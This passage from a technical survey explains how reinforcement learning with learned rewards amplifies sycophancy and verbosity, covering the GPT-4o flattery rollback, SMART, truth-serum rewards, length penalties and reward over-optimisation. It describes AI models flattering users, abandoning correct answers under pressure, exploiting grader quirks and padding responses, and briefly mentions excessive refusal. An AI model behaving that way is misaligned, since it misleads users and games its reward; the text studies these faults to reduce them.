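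The test doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers, but the flip rate can mislead. A model that answers "true" to everything never flips. A change from a wrong answer to a right one also counts as a flip, even though the user's opinion helped. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) therefore reports accuracy with and without the user's opinion, as well as the flip rate.

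### How a reward changes the amount of agreement

Developers call RL with a reward model trained on people's preferences reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the closed-form optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a weight w = exp(r/β) and then rescales. (They use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so their formulas look different.)

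Let g be any trait of a response that we can express as a number, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the optimal policy is

E_opt[g] = E_ref[g·w] / E_ref[w]

Subtracting the average under the reference model gives

E_opt[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w]) / E_ref[w] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w]

The numerator is the covariance of the trait and the weight, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. If β is large, w is approximately 1 + r/β, so the change in the trait is approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β.

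We can repeat this calculation from any later point by treating the current optimal policy as the new reference. If we lower the KL penalty slightly, so that 1/β rises by a small amount d, the trait's average value changes by d times its covariance with the reward under the current policy. This holds for any trait, including length. A trait that tends to occur in responses with high rewards will therefore increase, even if nobody intended to reward it.

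For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between responses with and without it, where p is the share of responses that have it. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing response gets 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. The optimal policy agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. A model that almost never agreed with the claim would change much less at moderate values of β, because p(1 − p) would be close to zero.

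The difference in average reward between correcting and agreeing responses determines whether training raises or lowers agreement only when β is large, which means training is light. Suppose all correcting responses earn 1, while 90% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 10% earn 4. Correcting responses then have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.4, and at β = 10 agreement falls from 20% to 19%. At β = 1, agreement rises to 37%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few agreeing responses that earn 4. Someone who tested only light training could therefore conclude that a reward model was safe, then get a sycophantic model from stronger training.

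### From judges' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the judges' preferences. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can produce this gap. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the judges' preferences, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of judges choosing the agreeing response in these comparisons are positive.

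The fitted reward can favour correction even when judges usually prefer agreement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons judges choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where the mistake is blatant, they choose it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the fitted reward slightly favours correction.

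Judges may also choose responses that agree with the user because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they do not test this.

They tested whether real reward models favour agreement. For each question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 responses instructed to endorse the mistake and 64 instructed to correct it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. Because the responses came from explicit instructions, this result shows how the reward models score agreement but not how often an ordinary model would write such responses.

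They tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by sampling N responses from an instruction-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of the change, though choosing among samples is not the same as training. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its SFT version, which fits the theory but doesn't isolate the cause.

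Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase on a given prompt is

λ = max(0, β·log(m_agree / m_correct))

where m_agree and m_correct are the average values of exp(r/β) among the reference model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, λ is 0.5 and the policy continues to agree 20% of the time. Among all policies that do not increase agreement, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that the uncorrected reward would produce, so it changes as little else as possible.

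The correction stops RL from adding sycophancy but does not remove any already present in the reference model. It also requires a detector for agreement and a way to know which claims are false. Shapira and colleagues present the method only in theory, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing among samples.

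### How much comes from preference training

The theory explains how preference training can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't establish that preference training causes most of it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B). The three benchmarks they used cover factual questions, opinions and personal advice.

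The models' sycophancy scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On factual questions, it lowered SmolLM3's rate of abandoning correct answers from 53.4% to 48.0% and raised OLMo 3's from 60.5% to 63.8%. Both changes are consistent with the covariance formula, because the direction depends on the preference data and on what the SFT model already does.

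The largest later increase came during RL with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training. In that stage, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Rewards that a program can check therefore do not guarantee less sycophancy on questions of opinion.

Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so the small models could have copied a bias that began in those larger models.

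Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human preferences directly in three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

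There were exceptions. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Preference data can therefore strongly reward sycophancy in one kind of conversation even when the data seem fairly harmless on average. Because agreement is appropriate in many cases, a reward model may also learn to favor it in general.

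Automated judges can introduce the same bias. The researchers searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, instructing the judge either to emphasise or to suppress each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge was told to emphasise the values. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

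### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change in training rewards led to a sycophantic update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

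OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including updates to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The covariance formula shows how such a change can reverse the direction of training. When developers combine two rewards in a weighted sum, each reward's covariance with agreement is weighted in the same way. Suppose agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary reward and +0.03 with users' ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.010, and training makes the model less agreeable. With weights of 0.5 each, the total is +0.005, and training makes it more agreeable, although neither reward has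 changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of its changes.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The model did well on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

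The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because one of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users rate flattery higher, training on those ratings produces more of it, and the same ratings then make the result look like an improvement. A test has to measure sycophancy separately to detect this.

### A sycophancy score as a reward

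OpenAI then used RL to reduce the same bias in GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This method resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later analysed, but it aims to reduce sycophancy below its starting level as well as to prevent an increase.

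On a fixed set of prompts that might elicit sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic responses was 69% lower with the fast version than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% lower for paying users.

The results from real users are stronger evidence than those from the fixed prompts, because they cover whatever people asked. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the fall came from the new reward. A model can also score well on a test that resembles its training reward by learning the grader's quirks.

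In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes taking anonymised conversations with the previous model, having GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labelling the responses automatically to estimate how often disallowed content appears. That rate doesn't measure sycophancy, but the same procedure could be used to estimate sycophancy before a release.

### SMART: rewarding steps of reasoning

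Two academic studies compare RL with SFT, which OpenAI's results do not, and their findings conflict. Both include two SFT methods as baselines. Synthetic-data SFT, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds invented user opinions to questions and trains the model to answer independently of them. Pinpoint tuning, which Wei Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that most affect sycophantic answers and trains only those heads.

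*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an RL method called SMART. SMART first runs a tree search, in which the model writes several possible next reasoning steps and continues from the promising ones. The search tries more branches when the model is less certain what to write next.

Each step receives a progress reward equal to how much it reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's answer. For example, moving from a 50–50 split between two answers to 90–10 lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33, for a reward of about 0.37 before normalisation. Becoming equally certain of the wrong answer would lower the entropy just as much, so the method also needs an outcome reward for a correct final answer. RL then trains the model on the stored reasoning with both rewards.

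Beigi and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on SycophancyEval, a benchmark of questions from several fields. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of correct answers after a user challenged a correct answer, and the second is the percentage when the question contained a user's mistake.

| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no pressure | 55.6, 48.9 | 51.9, 48.4 | 57.8, 56.7 |
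| Untrained, under pressure | 12.4, 6.8 | 18.3, 8.1 | 13.2, 11.5 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 30.7, not run | 36.8, not run | 39.6, not run |
| Synthetic-data SFT | not run, 20.1 | not run, 23.8 | not run, 21.6 |
| GRPO | 36.6, 28.0 | 30.8, 31.4 | 45.2, 37.0 |
| SFT on SMART's reasoning | 32.2, 22.7 | 37.5, 28.5 | 39.4, 32.8 |
| SMART | 51.6, 48.4 | 50.2, 42.6 | 59.6, 50.3 |

SMART recovered most of the accuracy that pressure had removed. (For Llama 2 with mistaken questions, the paper reports a gain of 31.6 points, but the two accuracies differ by 41.6.) Ordinary GRPO did better than the published SFT methods in five of the six comparisons, but pinpoint tuning beat it on Mistral.

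Comparing SMART with SFT on SMART's own reasoning best separates the effect of the training method from that of the data. RL was ahead by 13 to 26 points in every case. But the search also stores reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. RL can make such reasoning less likely, while SFT can only copy it or leave it out, so part of RL's advantage may come from learning from the mistakes in its data.

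SMART trains on reasoning collected before the updates began, whereas RL fine-tuning usually keeps training on new samples from the model as it changes.

### A reward without correct answers

Mytsyk and colleagues wanted a reward that needs neither correct answers nor human preferences. They took it from the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted.

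The argument for it is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, so the group as a whole tends to underestimate how common each honest opinion is. A person who repeats what someone else wants to hear lacks this private evidence and can expect a lower payment.

In Mytsyk and colleagues' version, the "people" are 64 responses that one model generates for the same true-or-false question, with a user's opinion attached. Each response gives an answer and a prediction of the percentage who will answer "true". Its reward is the sum of two scores:

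information score = log(actual share giving this answer / group's predicted share for it)

prediction score = x·log(y/x) + (1 − x)·log((1 − y)/(1 − x))

Here x is the share of responses that answered "true", and y is each response's prediction of that share. The group's predicted share is the geometric mean of these predictions.

Suppose the user wrongly believes that the answer is "true". Of ten responses, four agree with the user and six answer "false", and all ten predict an even split. The information score is log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for "true" and log(0.6/0.5) = +0.18 for "false". The prediction score is −0.02 for all ten responses because their prediction was slightly off. The total reward is −0.24 for agreeing with the user and +0.16 for disagreeing, so GRPO makes disagreement more likely.

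The prediction score is highest, at zero, when the prediction matches the actual share. A prediction of 90% "true" in this example would score −0.75. Accurate predictions matter because poor ones can reverse which answer gets the higher information score. If all ten responses had predicted only 20% "true", the four that agreed with the user would have scored log(0.4/0.2) = +0.69, and the other six would have scored −0.29.

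Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a sycophantic answer has a lower expected reward than an honest one in large enough groups. They assume that each response either reports an independent sample of the model's own belief or repeats the user's view, and that its prediction is the best one available. They do not prove that GRPO reaches an honest policy. The reward also concerns the model's belief, so it can't correct a false belief.

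SmolLM3-3B was trained on 800 questions and tested on 100 others. The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without pressure fell by two percentage points.

Removing the prediction score made the model collapse onto a single answer, as the theory suggested it might. The prediction score alone still lowered the flip rate by about 14 points. The theory doesn't explain this drop, because a response's own answer affects that score only through its small effect on the group's total.

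The large fall in flips comes from a single training run on one model, and the method was much less effective on other models. With the ordinary prompt, flips rose slightly on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. They fell by nine points on Phi-3 mini, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose a version saved before the model collapsed. In separate conversations with repeated pressure, all five models held their position for longer on average, and three of the gains were statistically significant.

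### Why the two comparisons disagree

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B with the two SFT methods, with SMART and with GRPO on correct answers. The table gives their results with the ordinary prompt.

| Method | Needs correct answers | Flips after training | Accuracy change under pressure | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with BTS | No | 4% | +13 points | 9.37 |
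| GRPO on correct answers | Yes | 5% | +17 points | 6.85 |
| Synthetic-data SFT | Yes | 1% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | Yes | 3% | +19 points | 0.11 |
| SMART | Yes | 17% | 0 | 1.10, excluding the search |

Here SFT did at least as well as RL, using about one eightieth of the compute. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 questions. The untrained model must have scored 78% or less in the synthetic-data run, because a gain of 22 points is impossible from a starting accuracy of 80%. Mytsyk and colleagues note that results can vary slightly between processors, but such variation is too small to explain SMART's poor result.

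The two papers probably disagree partly because they used different SFT data. Mytsyk and colleagues trained their synthetic-data SFT model on the correct answer to every question, both with and without the user's opinion, and tested it on questions from the same collection in the same format. Beigi and colleagues describe their version as fine-tuning on data designed to promote disagreement with incorrect prompts, which can teach a model to disagree without teaching it the right answer. They tested it on the varied questions of SycophancyEval.

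Beigi's models also had far more room to improve than SmolLM3. Under pressure, they answered between 7% and 18% of questions correctly before training, while SmolLM3 answered 80% correctly. True-or-false questions require little reasoning, so a method that rewards reasoning steps may have less to improve on them.

Tuning is another possible cause. Mytsyk and colleagues had to reconstruct SMART and acknowledge that their version differs from the original. They also trained every method with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, although the inventors of the SFT methods had not used it. Their result is therefore weak evidence against SMART as Beigi and colleagues ran it, but good evidence that SFT can match RL on this task, because that finding is unfavorable to their own method.

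SFT did not always work when the prompt changed. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, the model still flipped 19% of its answers after pinpoint tuning, which also lowered its accuracy under pressure by 12 points. The flip rate with synthetic-data SFT was still only 2%, so the failure was specific to pinpoint tuning in this set-up rather than general to SFT.

### Accepting valid corrections

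A model can avoid sycophancy by ignoring users altogether, but that would be another bias. Beigi and colleagues tested for this on 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user suggested the right answer and added "I am not sure". The table gives the percentage of these corrections that each model accepted.

| Model | Prompt to reason, no training | Synthetic-data SFT | GRPO | SMART |
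|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 75.2 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 72.1 |
| Mistral | 60.9 | 27.4 | 35.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 50.2 | 79.6 |

The untrained models accepted most valid corrections but also gave in to most mistaken users. After SFT on synthetic data, the models rejected more than half of the valid corrections. GRPO did only a little better, so training with RL did not prevent overcorrection. SMART accepted about as many valid corrections as the untrained models while resisting mistaken users far more often.

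The training examples help explain GRPO's result. Beigi and colleagues define the two kinds of sycophancy by cases in which a user challenges a correct answer or includes an error in the question. If training contains only such cases, a model that never follows the user earns as much reward as one that judges carefully. Careful judgement would earn more if training also included examples in which the user is right, because an outcome reward would then favour changing the answer. Beigi and colleagues attribute SMART's better balance to its reasoning, but they do not test which part of the method produces it.

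The flip test that Mytsyk and colleagues use cannot detect overcorrection, because a model that ignores every user gets a perfect score. Sometimes a model should flip. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a statement is false, and a user who is right about such statements 80% of the time says it is true. If the user's judgement is independent evidence, the chance that the statement is true rises from 40% to 73%, and the model should change its answer.

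Penalties for agreement carry the same risk if the detector cannot distinguish valid claims from false ones. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 divides the odds of agreeing by about 148. If the model would otherwise agree with 95% of correct users, mistakenly penalizing that agreement would reduce the rate to 11%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader accounts for whether the claim is valid, so it can distinguish a sycophantic response from a justified one. It also labels a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback. On 299 examples, its labels matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

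## Verbosity: correcting a biased reward model and what the correction displaces

The covariance formula implies that RL makes a model's responses longer if longer ones tend to get higher rewards. Some of the extra length is useful, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Length becomes a bias when the model adds words the question doesn't call for, and nobody has a simple way to determine how many words are unnecessary.

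### How length enters the reward and the policy

People choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring longer answers matches about 57% of the human votes in Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on such votes can exaggerate this tendency if length is easier to detect than quality.

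In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RL's apparent success came from length. They trained Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT, which has human comparisons of long answers to general questions; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has dialogues with automatically generated preferences. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. After PPO, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

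They then grouped the responses by length into 20-token bins and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Improvements within a bin, which can't come from a shift to longer responses, made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD, but 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit before training.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

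reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. An automated judge preferred the resulting models to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO with a learned reward model scored 58%, 58% and 63%. The judge may itself favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers simply picked the longest of eight responses from the SFT model, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those of the length-trained models. Training on length evidently improved something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

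### Optimising an imperfect reward too far

A reward model with a length bias still gives some useful guidance, so training on it can help at first and do harm later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which true reward falls as the reward-model score rises.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for large numbers of human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained and validated smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

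The gold reward rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For RL, the curve that fitted best was

gold reward = d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold reward is back at its starting level when d is about 2.7 times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

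Random error in the reward model would not produce such a peak. If its score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would still mean a higher true reward on average, though the true reward would rise by less than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else causes the fall. A learned preference for length is a plausible cause, because extra words eventually stop helping while the score may keep rising. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it counted any length bias in the gold model as true quality.

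Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, in a study that Lamparth and colleagues summarise. They trained a model with GRPO, using scores that a weak language model assigned by checking each response against a rubric. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90% of the weight, and longer responses met more of them. Judges without the rubric rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. When the weak grader credited the model with meeting a criterion for the first time, a stronger panel rejected the credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% later. The ratings come from a single training run.

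### Three ways to correct the length bias

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried a version of this, training failed to raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty reduced the average response from 94 tokens to 72, but the judge preferred the resulting responses to those from ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, so developers put a length term in the training objective instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this doesn't relieve over-optimisation and may make it worse.

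A second repair separates length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN (Lichang Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to, and RL uses only the second. According to Lamparth and colleagues, policies trained this way beat ordinary ones at the same response length. Bu and colleagues later re-implemented ODIN and found no advantage, but they compared the policies at the same training step, when their response lengths differed. They also proposed keeping the length output and varying its weight by prompt, because some questions need long answers.

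Balancing the preference data so that the longer response wins no more often than the shorter one has a similar aim. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned little from that dataset apart from length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

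The third repair calibrates the reward model's scores without changing the model. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract the curve's value from each score. This assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. In their own tests, direct preference optimisation on the calibrated scores raised win rates by 7 to 9.5 percentage points on a benchmark that adjusts for length.

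Lamparth and colleagues tested the same calibration on five reward models, each used to choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt. One reward model went from mildly favouring long responses (+0.065) to favouring short ones more strongly (−0.138).

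The two correlations can differ because prompts differ. If prompts that need long answers also tend to get high scores, the fitted curve will be too steep and the correction will favour short answers to any given prompt. GRPO and best-of-64 selection compare only responses to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects the policy. The calibrated choices had win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against the uncorrected ones. On school mathematics problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of one reward model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues used one standard strength for the correction, and tuning it for each reward model might have given better results.

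### A penalty that shortened answers and made more of them wrong

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* tests what else changes when a length penalty works. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and used four random seeds for each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). Each run lasted 600 steps, with four responses per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

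They then measured stated confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

| Measurement | Base model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
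| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

RL without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. At λ = 8, the changes in length, confidence, calibration and TriviaQA accuracy were statistically significant, but the changes in MMLU accuracy and the share of correct answers abandoned were not. Checking only length and MMLU accuracy would have made the penalty look successful.

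Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a correction removes one way of earning reward and training shifts the policy towards another. They expected a length penalty to affect confidence because models often write longer answers when they are unsure, adding qualifications, while reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The penalty therefore further discourages hedging, which the reward model already scored too low.

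This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which accounts for most of the increase in overconfidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of that increase coming from extra wrong answers and 0.04 from higher stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores in these runs, or whether the penalty led to more refusals.

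The size of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, responses were about as long as the base model's, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of what four seeds can detect. The damage was clear at λ = 8, where responses became shorter than they had been before any RL. The four models trained with that penalty varied widely, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

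Two other studies, both described by Lamparth and colleagues, make displacement more plausible in general. Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same Skywork reward model and found ten features that it rewarded but a stronger judge penalized, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other models with a length penalty, but quality still fell late in training. The remaining fault was excessive refusal, although they did not measure whether the penalty had increased it.

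### Three possible answers to one question

An invented example shows how a length penalty can favour wrong answers. Suppose that before RL, a model gives each of three answers to a question a third of the time. The reward model gives higher scores to longer and more confident answers. With β = 0.5, the closed-form optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score/0.5). The penalty is 0.5 points per 100 tokens.

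| Answer | Tokens | Score | Share without penalty | Score after penalty | Share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 300 | 2.0 | 75% | 0.5 | 29% |
| Short, correct | 100 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.5 | 29% |
| Short, confident, wrong | 100 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.7 | 43% |

The penalty reduces the average length from about 250 tokens to 157, as intended, but nearly triples the share of wrong answers. The two short answers lose the same number of points, so the short wrong answer stays about 1.5 times as common as the short correct one. About 60% of the probability the long answer loses therefore goes to the wrong answer. A smaller penalty would move less probability but divide it the same way.

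The original length bias partly hid the confidence bias, because the extra points for length kept the long, correct answer well ahead. To shorten the answers safely, a developer must also remove the wrong answer's advantage. Taking another point off the wrong answer's score reduces its share to 9%, and the average length is then about 191 tokens. This requires knowing that the answer is wrong. With the scoring-rule rewards for confidence, that knowledge comes from checking each answer.

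### Why a fixed set of responses cannot certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the optimal policy before and after each correction to see whether true quality rose and whether any unwanted trait other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted trait changes | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
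| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They read the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality. The outcome can also depend on the responses used to estimate the correction, so a correction fitted to human judgements may work differently from one fitted to those of an automated judge.

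Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by counting how often it scores the better of two responses higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Their proof changes only the reference model, so all the test results stay the same, but the optimal policies fall into all four categories.

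To see why, suppose another reference model writes the wrong one of the three answers only 1% of the time and the two correct ones equally often. The same penalty then shortens its average response from about 276 tokens to 199 and raises the wrong answer's share only from 0.4% to 1.5%. A test on the three answers would show that the corrected reward model scores the wrong one highest, but the result would be the same for both reference models, even though the penalty ruins the first policy and does little harm to the second.

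Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in scale. Halving every score in the original example leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect as doubling β, which raises the wrong answer's share from 15% to 25%.

They also prove that it is enough to measure true quality and every other unwanted trait in the responses of both optimal policies. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but the condition is hard to meet because nobody can list every unwanted trait in advance. In practice, they recommend training or selecting responses with the corrected reward, using at least two different reference models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside an independent measure of correctness. Passing these checks would show only that none of the measured traits had replaced the original bias.

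They include sycophancy partly because it can vary with length. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. The responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, though the penalty experiment found no significant change in how often the model gave in to objections.

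Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reports enough to certify success by this standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests, and some of the same researchers had developed one of the two methods. Twelve others report better policies but don't measure enough other traits, and the remaining thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. Most of these corrections may well have worked. Researchers rarely check for displacement, so the survey can't show how often it happens.

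The classification of the length penalty that Park and colleagues (2024) added to direct preference optimisation is also open to dispute. With the penalty, the win rate on a summarisation task fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting of β. Park and colleagues described the difference as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run.

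### Discounting biased judgements

Another approach is to correct the judgements before they shape the reward model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which a person relies too heavily on the first information received. They give each comparison i its own weight w_i in the Bradley–Terry formula:

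P(chosen response preferred) = σ(w_i·(r_chosen − r_rejected)), with w_i = σ(k·(θ − D_i))

D_i is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. In the larger experiment, k is 30 and θ is 0.4. A comparison with D_i = 0.3 therefore gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D_i = 0.5 gets 0.05.

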